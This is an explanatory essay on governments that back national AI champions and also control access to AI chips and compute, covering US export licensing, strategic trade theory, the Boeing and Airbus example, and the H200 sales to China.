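# Governments as backers of national AI companies and as custodians of access to computing power

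## Computing power, national champions and the idea of a neutral custodian

Compute is the processing power that developers need to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Many governments regard advanced AI as decisive for economic growth, military strength and influence abroad, and they support domestic companies that build it. They also decide who may buy scarce chips, who gets time on public supercomputers and, more recently, who may use certain models. They often describe these decisions as serving everyone.

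An American rule of November 2026 shows how the two roles meet. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an export licence, meaning government permission to send a controlled item abroad, for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that a buyer in one of these countries may pass the chips on to someone Washington does not want to have them. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States need no such licence, provided that whoever ships the chips files reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore use this exemption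 to fill a data centre in Malaysia, while a Japanese competitor there cannot. Washington may have less to fear from companies that it can easily watch and punish, and it may also have given them an advantage in five foreign markets.

### Why governments can control compute

AI chips are easier for governments to monitor than software, which crosses borders at almost no cost. Chips have to be designed, manufactured, shipped and installed, and several of these steps depend on very few companies. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. About half came from the American company Nvidia, whose chips provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. TSMC manufactures nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Making them requires lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which print circuits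 onto silicon, and high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A government with legal authority over one of these companies can slow the whole trade.

Supply is tight as well as concentrated. Epoch AI found that in 2025 four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% by value of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. That left little for newcomers, including those backed by governments.

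The finished machines are also hard to hide, because their sites use so much power that officials notice when they are connected to a grid. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was using about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, enough power for roughly 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

### How compute is divided

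Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is rough because a chip's usefulness depends on the job. The world had 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI).

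Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the AI compute delivered since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including the chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. The largest sites also differ widely in size. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. A delay in granting a licence can therefore have much of the same effect as a refusal, because a buyer who waits nine months enters a market about twice the size of the one it applied to join.

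The location of compute does not determine who owns it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The owners are not always the users, since OpenAI and its rival Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

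| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

All five are American or have American parent companies. Their combined 6.1 million is a little over a third of the world's stock. Much of the rest runs more ordinary systems, such as those that choose advertisements and recommend posts.

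Estimates of Chinese holdings are the least reliable, because ownership figures built from company accounts leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's compute but only about 4% of the world's, so export controls are widely evaded but still limit how much compute China has. Chinese companies can also rent time on machines in other countries. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

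### Patrons and custodians

A government acts as a patron when it helps chosen companies through money, orders, licences, computing time or diplomacy, often arguing that the whole economy benefits. A national champion is a company that the government favours because the company is domestic and strategically important. A custodian is a body that controls access to a resource on behalf of others, who expect fair treatment. Neutral stewardship is a stricter form of custody that requires treating similar applicants alike, whatever their nationality or political standing.

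Governments own little of the world's AI compute. They act as custodians mostly by granting or refusing permission, above all through export licences, and only public supercomputers are in their custody because they own them. Not all governments claim to be neutral. In its press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI in general), the Bureau of Industry and Security openly pairs a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" with the protection of national security.

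A government can be partial in two ways, which call for different evidence. It may prefer its own country's companies to foreign ones, as the exemption for American buyers appears to do, since any American company can use it, large or small. Or it may prefer some domestic companies to others, as when a ministry picks one developer as its national champion and leaves local rivals to pay market prices. A policy of the first kind can also have the second effect, because an exemption for data centres abroad is worth most to the companies that build them, and those are largely the same few American giants that already own most of the chips.

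Neither form of partiality is corruption, in which an official trades public power for private gain. A parliament can vote openly to subsidise a national champion without anyone profiting personally. A corrupt official may have no favourites and sell licences to anyone who pays, including foreigners. An investigator establishes corruption by looking for payments and favours, and partiality by comparing decisions.

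### When unequal treatment is justified

Comparison alone will not settle the matter, though, because the duty is to treat *like* applicants alike, and a buyer who would pass chips to a hostile army is not like one who would not. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, one of the five countries in the American rule, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reads the gap as a likely trace of smuggling. Customs offices classify goods differently, so the figures are suggestive rather than conclusive. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, uses Chinese government records as well as trade and company data, and also identifies shipment through Southeast Asia as one of the routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach China. Given this evidence, a reasonable official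 could want to check who is buying.

The smuggling evidence supports a licence requirement for Malaysia, but it has much less bearing on which companies should be exempt. An American parent company is within reach of American courts and has a great deal to lose, which is a real security reason to trust it more. But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude measure of risk, and a Japanese or German cloud company with inspected sites might be just as safe. Two kinds of evidence would help show whether the exemption protects security or favours American companies: how often chips have been diverted from American buyers and from other foreign buyers, and whether a non-American company that offered the same reports and allowed inspections could obtain the same exemption.

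### Five questions for any case

The same reasoning applies to a grant of supercomputer time or a decision about who may use a model. Five questions bring out most of what an outsider can learn:

1. Who makes the decision, and who gains from it?
2. Has the government published its criteria?
3. Does it treat like applicants alike?
4. Can an applicant appeal against a refusal?
5. Does the government disclose its decisions?

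Suppose a ministry in a mid-sized country runs a public supercomputer and has 1,200 chips free for the coming year. The country's largest AI company, which is one-fifth state-owned, asks for 800, although it already owns 5,000. A group of public hospitals wants 800 to train a model that reads scans; it has no other machine and cannot afford to rent one. A local start-up with a foreign owner asks for 400 to work on translation, and it cannot afford to rent computing power elsewhere. The ministry gives the AI company 800 chips, the hospitals 400 and the start-up none. It tells the start-up that its foreign owner poses a security risk.

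The officials who made the decision also manage the state's shares in the AI company, so the decision benefits their own portfolio. This is a conflict of interest, though not yet corruption. The call for applications promised chips to projects of "strategic value" without defining the term. The AI company has a joint venture with the start-up's foreign owner and shares its models there, which exposes the country to the same danger the ministry cited when it refused the start-up. The refusal letter names nobody to whom the start-up could object. A press release lists the winners, but not the refusals or the number of chips each winner received. Given these answers, security looks like a cover for patronage.

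The start-up would have good reason to believe what it was told if the ministry had announced beforehand that it would bar any applicant whose foreign partners answer to a hostile government, and had applied this rule to the joint venture as well. The same would be true if the ministry had let a judge with security clearance read the file. The start-up would still be refused and no better off.

The five questions test how far outsiders can check a decision, which is not quite the same as whether the decision was right. A government acting on sound intelligence that it cannot publish may do poorly on all five while keeping chips from a real smuggler. Conversely, a published rule that reserves every chip for domestic companies, with a proper appeals board and full disclosure, would do well on most of the questions and still be patronage.

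### What "neutral" could mean

Even a ministry with no favourites would have to decide what fairness requires. It could apply the same procedure to every eligible applicant, such as a queue, a lottery or, most simply, equal shares. It could allocate by need and first serve applicants who cannot get computing power elsewhere. Or it could allocate by merit and give the chips to whoever is likely to achieve the most with them. Suppose an expert panel ranks the AI company's project first, the start-up's second and the hospitals' third, and that under the merit rule the ministry meets each request in full, in that order, until the chips run out.

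| Applicant | Chips requested | Equal shares | By need | By merit | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 800 | 400 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Hospitals | 800 | 400 | 800 | 0 | 400 |
| Start-up | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The hospitals can get everything they asked for or nothing, depending on the allocation rule, and either result can be defended honestly. So an applicant does not prove bias by showing that it would have won under another rule. But a ministry that settles on its rule after reading the applications can choose the winner by choosing the rule. Allocation by merit also favours companies that already have computing power, because a company with 5,000 chips of its own has had more chances to build a record that impresses a panel. The conflict between need and merit is sharper between countries. Allocation by need would send chips towards the many countries that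 share 18% of the world's supply, while allocation by merit, if past results are the measure, would send most of them back to the United States.

The start-up, by contrast, would receive 400 chips under any of the three rules, so disagreement about what fairness means cannot explain why it gets none. Whether the refusal is justified depends entirely on the security claim.

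## Why governments back their own AI companies

From the early nineteenth century, most economists held that a country gains nothing by subsidising its exporters, because competition passes the subsidy on to foreign customers as lower prices. Spencer and Brander (1983), in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, worked out an exception for industries with so few companies that each can earn more than a normal return and plans its investment around what its rivals will do. In these industries, a government can move profit from a foreign company to a domestic one by subsidising research or exports.

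Economists call this strategic trade policy. As Spencer and Brander (2008) point out in *Strategic Trade Policy*, "strategic" here refers to the contest between companies and has no military meaning. Officials who call AI strategic usually make a separate argument, that armies need it or that a country cannot do without it.

### How a subsidy can capture a market

In *Is Free Trade Passé?*, Krugman (1987) explained the mechanism with invented figures for two aircraft makers, Boeing in America and Airbus in Europe. Each can build a 150-seat airliner or stay out of the market, which has room for only one producer. All the customers are outside America and Europe, so each side's gain is its company's profit minus any subsidy from its taxpayers.

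| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing builds | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| Boeing stays out | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

Boeing has a head start and commits first. Airbus would lose 5 by following, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100. Now suppose that, before Boeing commits, European governments promise Airbus 10 if it builds the aircraft, whatever Boeing does. Airbus can then expect 5 if Boeing builds and 110 if Boeing does not, so it will build in either case. Boeing's managers can work this out, so they stay out rather than lose 5. Airbus earns 110, of which taxpayers supplied 10, so Europe is 100 better off. America loses the 100 that Boeing would have earned. This depends on Boeing's managers believing the promise, because they would build anyway if they expected Europe to back out.

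Washington can make the same promise. If each government offers its company 10, each company earns 5 when both build and 110 when it builds alone, so both build. Each company then reports a profit of 5, but its government has spent 10, so the country loses 5 overall. A national champion's profits are therefore poor evidence that backing it was worth the money.

In Krugman's figures, Europe gains 100 if its subsidy keeps Boeing out and loses 5 if it does not, so the subsidy pays on average whenever the chance of success is above about 5%. A government that was sure its rival would subsidise would do better to give up and get 0 than to lose 5. But each government would rather the other gave up, and Spencer and Brander call the outcome of this contest indeterminate. Whoever commits first has the advantage, which is a reason to announce large sums early.

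Spencer and Brander also give an example in which both companies make money without subsidies. Each country earns 25 if neither government subsidises. If only one does, its country earns 35 and the other earns 5. If both do, each earns 10. Whatever the other does, each government does better by subsidising, so both end up with 10 instead of 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty against subsidies would benefit both countries. A treaty is harder to reach in the aircraft example, because one country would get nothing and the other 100 unless the winner compensated the loser.

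AI only partly fits the aircraft example. Developers spend enormous sums before they can sell anything, and few companies can afford to, but at least five American developers already compete at or near the frontier. Krugman warned that where a market can support four or five companies, competition removes most of the excess profit, so a subsidy ends up benefiting foreign customers. If European or Korean taxpayers pay for one more frontier developer, the main effect may be lower AI prices for customers everywhere.

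This objection applies less to Krugman's other economic argument. Research produces knowledge that the company paying for it cannot keep to itself. If that knowledge spreads mainly by personal contact, as in Silicon Valley, nearby companies benefit, and a country has good reason to want the industry at home. If foreign rivals can learn the same things by taking a product apart, the country that paid for the research shares the benefit with everyone. AI research is probably a mixture of the two. Anyone can read a published paper, but much of the skill of training a very large model stays with the people who have done it.

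### Security, dependence and leverage

Officials concerned with security may accept a loss that an economist would not. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration described "a race to achieve global dominance" and predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". David Sacks, the president's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States had to win this race to remain the leading economic and military power, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" (both quoted in *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Katten). In his preamble to the plan, the president wrote of breakthroughs that could "reshape the global balance of power" (quoted in Carvao, *What Trump's AI Action Plan Means*, 2025).

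Military planners want the best models for their own forces, and they want adversaries to have worse ones. They also worry about supply, since a country that buys its AI abroad may lose access to it in a dispute. "We have seen how dependencies can be used against us," Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament in 2025, according to Science Business' *Europe’s independence hinges on innovation, von der Leyen says*. A domestic model can be worth having even if it is more expensive and somewhat worse than the best foreign one, provided it would keep working in a crisis. This is a good argument for some domestic capacity, but a much weaker one for having the world's largest AI industry or refusing chips to friendly countries.

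The supplier's government sees the same dependence as leverage. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that networks of finance, communication and supply tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining where everyone else already is. Companies build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over them can use them to collect the information that passes through, which the paper calls the panopticon effect, or to cut off an adversary, which it calls the chokepoint effect. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign companies, some of which may have had no presence in America. The penalties mattered largely because of America's importance to the global financial network. A government may not have to carry out such a threat to benefit from it, and *The Uses and Abuses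 of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it brings.

According to Farrell and Newman, a government needs both physical or legal authority over the hub and the laws and agencies to use that authority. The United States can oblige internet companies to hand over information, but it has no domestic institution for cutting other countries off the internet. It meets both conditions for AI chips, because the leading designers are American companies and the Bureau of Industry and Security can refuse them export licences.

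However, profit and leverage call for different policies. A government that wants its own AI developers to capture a market has a reason to keep chips from their foreign competitors. If it wants leverage, it needs foreigners to keep buying chips, because it can only threaten to cut off a supply they already have.

### The case against neutrality

These motives give sceptics an argument that no government in a strong position can be a neutral custodian of compute:

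1. The government believes that a lead in AI is decisive.
2. It controls a scarce input that AI companies need.
3. It can improve its lead by favouring its own companies when it distributes that input.
4. Nothing binds it to do otherwise.
5. Its promise to treat foreign applicants equally is therefore not credible.

A promise is credible if whoever made it will still have reason to keep it when the time comes. Officials may sincerely promise equal treatment but find two years later that breaking the promise has become the better choice. A foreign company that has built its business on their chips by then is very vulnerable. Economists call this a commitment problem, and applicants who foresee it will trust the promise less from the start.

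This reason for backing national companies depends only on whether a government believes that a lead in AI is decisive. American officials have stated their belief plainly, but the European position is less settled. In September 2026 von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe could draw the greatest value from frontier technology without developing it (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, 2026). A year earlier she had treated European AI as essential to the continent's independence. In August she called AI "an economic and technological battle" (The National, *Don’t be a spectator*, 2026), and in November she said Europe needed to invest €500 billion or more to become technologically independent (Anadolu Ajansı, *AB yapay zekada teknolojik bağımsızlığın yolunu arıyor*). The August and November statements are consistent with the September 2026 speech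 if the battle is about using AI well. A government that thinks this way has less reason to favour a domestic frontier developer. It also depends more on other governments to treat its companies fairly, because its factories and hospitals will run on foreign models.

The United States has some control over the supply of chips, a scarce input for AI. Most governments have few chips to distribute, so backing their own AI companies gives no reason to doubt their neutrality over chips. Even the American position depends on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. Farrell and Newman expect governments to have to work together where the hubs lie in several jurisdictions, and each of these partners has its own companies to protect. Control can also lead other countries to develop substitutes. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly of the communications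 infrastructure behind international trade and planned to use it against enemy economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. China is spending on domestic chips for the same reason.

Krugman doubted that governments know enough to make favouritism work. In the aircraft example, Europe succeeds because its officials know every figure in the table and can predict Boeing's response, but no real ministry has information like that. Even the choice between a subsidy and a tax can be unclear. Spencer and Brander note that a subsidy usually makes sense when companies compete by choosing how much to produce, whereas a tax on exports may be better when they compete on price. A favoured industry also draws engineers and money away from other industries, which may have been more valuable. When the stock of public chips is fixed, giving chips to the champion leaves fewer for users such as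 hospitals and start-ups.

The favoured companies can also capture the policy. They gain a great deal from it, while its cost is spread thinly across everyone else, so they lobby harder and know the details better than anyone who might object. Krugman cited American trade policy in sugar and lumber as a reason to distrust officials' objectivity. In a later essay he complained that mercantilists, who treat trade as a contest between nations, use strategic trade theory "as a drunk uses a lamppost", for support rather than light. In AI, officials also need the companies' technical knowledge. In September 2026 the American vice president spoke of preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Close cooperation may well teach officials things they would otherwise miss, but it also gives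 the companies more chances to argue for their own interests.

These are good reasons for a government to avoid favouritism, but they should not reassure a foreign applicant. Officials who overestimate their ability to pick winners will still try to, and officials influenced by a national champion are more likely to favour it. The sceptics need only a weaker form of their third premise, that the government thinks favouritism helps or listens to people who say it does.

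The least accurate premise is that nothing binds the government. Farrell and Newman give several examples of law getting in the way, including European privacy rules that limit the data internet companies may collect, and so what European governments can get from them. Their history of SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, is closer to the allocation of compute, because an outside authority made the custodian of a scarce network accept an applicant it did not want. SWIFT had refused to admit La Poste, the French postal service, because it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to follow an open-access model.

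However, the Commission was disciplining a company, and there is no comparable authority over a government that controls a hub. The government's own courts and legislature can restrain it, but foreigners have much less access to these than domestic companies and citizens do. Farrell and Newman write that a new external threat can lead a country to change such restraints, although people at home often resist because they fear the new powers will be used against them. Governments have also tried to bind each other by treaty, with mixed results.

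Strategic trade theory assumes that governments can commit themselves. In its example of Boeing and Airbus, Boeing stays out of the market only because it believes Europe will subsidize Airbus. A government's promise to support a national champion is easier to believe than a promise to treat the champion's foreign competitor fairly, because the champion has more ways to enforce it. Airbus can sue a European government over an unpaid subsidy, and its workers vote in European elections. A foreign company applying for compute usually can neither sue nor count on its workers' votes.

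### When a patron keeps its word

Suppose a government has one block of chips to allocate and has promised it to whoever can make the best use of it. A foreign user would gain 120 from the chips and a home user 100. A neutral custodian chooses the foreign user. A patron values the strategic benefit of having the work done at home at 30, which raises the home user's total to 130, so it chooses the home user. The patron gains 130 − 120 = 10, by its own reckoning, from breaking its promise. It will keep the promise only if it would lose more than 10 by breaking it, through lost business, retaliation or legal penalties.

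This generously assumes that the patron values a foreigner's gain as much as a citizen's. Many governments would not. If the patron gives the foreign user's gain a weight *w*, from 0 to 1, it keeps its promise only when it would lose more than 130 − 120*w* by breaking it.

| Weight on the foreign user's gain | Value of keeping the promise | Value of breaking it | Cost needed to keep the patron honest |
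|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 130 | More than 10 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 130 | More than 70 |
| 0 | 0 | 130 | More than 130 |

A patron that ignores foreigners has reason to break its promise even without a strategic motive. It would still prefer the home user's 100 to nothing if the extra 30 were removed.

If foreign gains get full weight in the example, the patron and the neutral custodian disagree only when the foreign user's gain is between 100 and 130. Both choose the foreign user above 130 and the home user below 100. A long list of foreign companies that received chips is therefore weak evidence of neutrality, because a patron would have approved many of them too. Close cases, in which a foreign applicant was slightly better than a domestic rival, are more informative. Outsiders can identify them only if the government discloses its refusals and its scores, which is why disclosure is one of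 the five questions.

### What could raise the cost

Retaliation is the most obvious deterrent, but the actual dispute over Boeing and Airbus shows how slowly it can work. In 2004 the United States and the European Union accused each other at the World Trade Organization (WTO) of illegally subsidising their aircraft makers. After years of litigation the WTO found both at fault, with about $18 billion of aid to Airbus, more than four times the American sum, according to Macmillan's *EU Seeks $12 Billion from U.S. over Boeing Aid*. The winner of a complaint may raise tariffs on unrelated goods, and in past disputes the two sides had picked politically sensitive ones such as Florida orange juice and French cheese. They agreed a truce only after 17 years and set up a working group to look at lending on market terms, openness about research funding and equivalent support on each side, as described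 in Pearson's *Truce between Boeing and Airbus*.

Subsidies are hard to value, partly because they take many forms. Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute of World Economics, describes an exchange-rate guarantee for German Airbus that could become a sizable subsidy if the dollar stayed below 1.80 marks, with a payment of some 240 million marks in 1990 alone. Preferential access to compute would be at least as hard to value. The AI market also grows so quickly that a company that lost its chips could not wait 17 years for a remedy.

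To retaliate, a country also needs something to withhold. The Netherlands could answer an American refusal by withholding lithography machines, and South Korea could withhold memory chips, though both would hurt their own companies. Malaysia has far less to withhold. The threat of retaliation therefore protects applicants whose countries control part of the supply chain, while applicants from most of the world have to accept whatever the patron offers.

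A government's concern for its reputation protects even small applicants, because breaking its word to a small country may frighten larger customers. Customers who fear depending on a supplier can build an alternative, as banks did with SWIFT. In the 1970s the bank now called Citibank developed its own messaging system and hoped to sell it to others. Its American competitors and a number of European banks feared becoming dependent on it, so they built SWIFT as a cooperative, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions used it. Chip buyers who distrust Washington can look for an alternative too, although a factory for advanced chips is much harder to build than a messaging system.

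How much a government values its reputation depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose breaking the promise in the example would cost the patron 3 a year in lost orders. Over five years that is 15, more than the 10 it would gain, so it keeps its word. If its officials think the race will be settled in 18 months, they count only 4.5 and break the promise. Talk of a short race is common. At the end of November 2026 an EU envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

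Some argue that a dominant country should want open access anyway, because it earns money from every sale, its products become the standard, and its customers have less reason to develop alternatives. The American government seems to accept part of this. Its web page *AI Action Plan* lists a July 2025 order on promoting exports of the American "AI technology stack", meaning chips, models and the software around them. Such a policy can help foreign buyers get better technology sooner. It still favours American sellers over foreign ones, and it doesn't prevent the government from cutting a buyer off later.

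After the 1997 ruling opened SWIFT's network, more institutions joined and came to depend on it. That made exclusion a heavier penalty, and the United States and its allies, when they agree, can now use SWIFT to cut countries off from international payments. Similarly, a foreign company that gets American chips today on the same terms as everyone else still has to consider what would happen to its access if its government fell out with Washington.

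## American licences for AI chips sold to China

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China on security grounds. By January 2026 it was ready to approve exports of a chip it had previously refused to license, and it had arranged to collect 25% of the chip's value at the US border.

### How permission acquired a price

The Biden administration's controls required a licence to send certain advanced chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally refused one. After BIS tightened the limits in 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within them. In April 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS told Nvidia and its American competitor AMD by letter that they now needed licences to send the H20 and AMD's MI308 to China.

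Three months later the administration said it would approve H20 sales after all, as part of a deal with Beijing. American negotiators rarely bring security controls into trade talks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*. In August 2025 it emerged that Nvidia and AMD would also have to pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling the two chips in China. President Trump told reporters that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had asked for permission to sell the H20. "I want you to pay us as a country something," Trump said he replied. Trump first asked for 20%, and they settled on 15%.

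Trump also called the H20 "obsolete" and said China already had an equivalent. That is an argument for lifting the restriction, but not for making Nvidia pay. Some career staff at BIS, including lawyers, learned of the arrangement from the press, and a BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licences did not specify the payment.

The next chip, Nvidia's H200, has between six and seven times the H20's processing performance. Trump discussed chip purchases with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in October 2025. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and that the United States would receive 25% of the proceeds, a payment he called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Huang had lobbied for the change for months. BIS published the licensing rule on 13 January 2026,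 and Trump signed the tariff the next day.

### What the January rule requires

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, it exchanges less than 6,500 gigabytes of data a second with its memory, and it was on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet these conditions, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

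BIS used to review applications for such chips under a presumption of denial, which means that it expected to refuse. Qualifying chips now get a case-by-case review, which works as follows:

1. The exporter reports how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers. It certifies that the Chinese order will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from them.
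2. It shows that its sales to China stay within a volume limit.
3. It confirms that no military, intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or use them remotely. It also describes the buyer's security and customer screening, and lists remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.
4. BIS and other agencies approve or refuse the application.
5. Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory tests the chips, or a sample of them, in the United States. It certifies that they are no more powerful than the exporter stated.

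Under the volume limit, the total processing performance of a product shipped to China can be at most half of what American customers have received for domestic use since its launch. If Nvidia had delivered 2 million H200s to American customers, it could send 1 million to China. BIS wants to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. The limit is loose because each qualifying product has its own allowance, which grows with American sales. But American companies can also buy Blackwell chips, so their advantage would be greater than two to one.

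BIS uses the rule's supply conditions to support American chip users, putting them ahead of Chinese customers. The conditions have little to do with China's army, and they offer nothing to a German or Indian company that has to wait because of a Chinese order. The GAIN AI Act, a bill before Congress, would similarly give American businesses the chance to buy advanced chips before exporters could sell them to China, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

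Only exports from the United States qualify. BIS still refuses by default to license chips shipped to China from a third country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America before sending them to China. The laboratory test gives this detour a security purpose, and the route also takes the chips through American customs.

### Collecting the money at the border

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs American export licences, forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. The 15% arrangement risked breaking both rules, because companies would pay in return for permission to export. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing under President Biden, told Export Compliance Daily that the legal authority was "murky" even if the payments were side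 deals outside the licensing process.

An import tariff has a different legal basis, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation, argues that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs and that a 25% tariff will encourage domestic production. The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggests in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* that the tariff may let the government collect its 25% without breaching the ban on licence fees.

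The tariff's details fit that suggestion better than they fit the official rationale. The tariff applies only to chips within two narrow ranges of technical specifications, with the H200 in one and the MI325X in the other.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case review | Below 21,000 | Below 6,500 |
| Lower tariff window | 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 |
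| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 |
| Higher tariff window | 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 |

Even within these windows, importers pay nothing on chips for large American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies and most other domestic uses. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported, which do not make America more dependent on foreign factories. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but the proclamation rules this out. Nvidia can avoid the tariff on a sale to Japan by shipping directly from Taiwan, but the licensing rule requires it to send chips for China through America, where they are taxed.

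The government can argue that the tariff is an ordinary import duty. An importer owes it whether or not BIS grants a licence, and the president called it the first phase of a plan that might later include much broader duties on chips. A court might accept that argument, or it might treat the tariff as an export charge under another name, because Trump had announced 25% as a condition of H200 sales a month earlier. Peter Harrell, a former official on Biden's National Security Council, did not expect Nvidia or AMD to challenge the 15% payment, since both had agreed to it. Companies probably won't challenge the tariff either, because those that want licences have little reason to sue the government that grants them.

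The tariff may also raise less than the announced share of revenue, because it applies to a chip's value when it enters the United States. If Nvidia declared a chip at $20,000 and sold it in China for $30,000, the 25% duty would be $5,000, or about 17% of the sale price.

### What China bought

Licences came slowly, and deliveries were slower. Nvidia said in February 2026 that it had a licence for a small number of H200s, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). By the summer the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the quantity shipped was "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

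Beijing was the main obstacle. Chinese customs had stopped clearing the chips in January, and officials told companies to buy them only if necessary, as part of a wider effort to build up domestic chipmakers. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

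Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. An H200 performs as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the Hong Kong stock equals about 600,000 H100s. That is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and roughly 30% of all the compute China then had. If Beijing lets these chips in, the licensing policy will have had a large effect on China's supply of compute.

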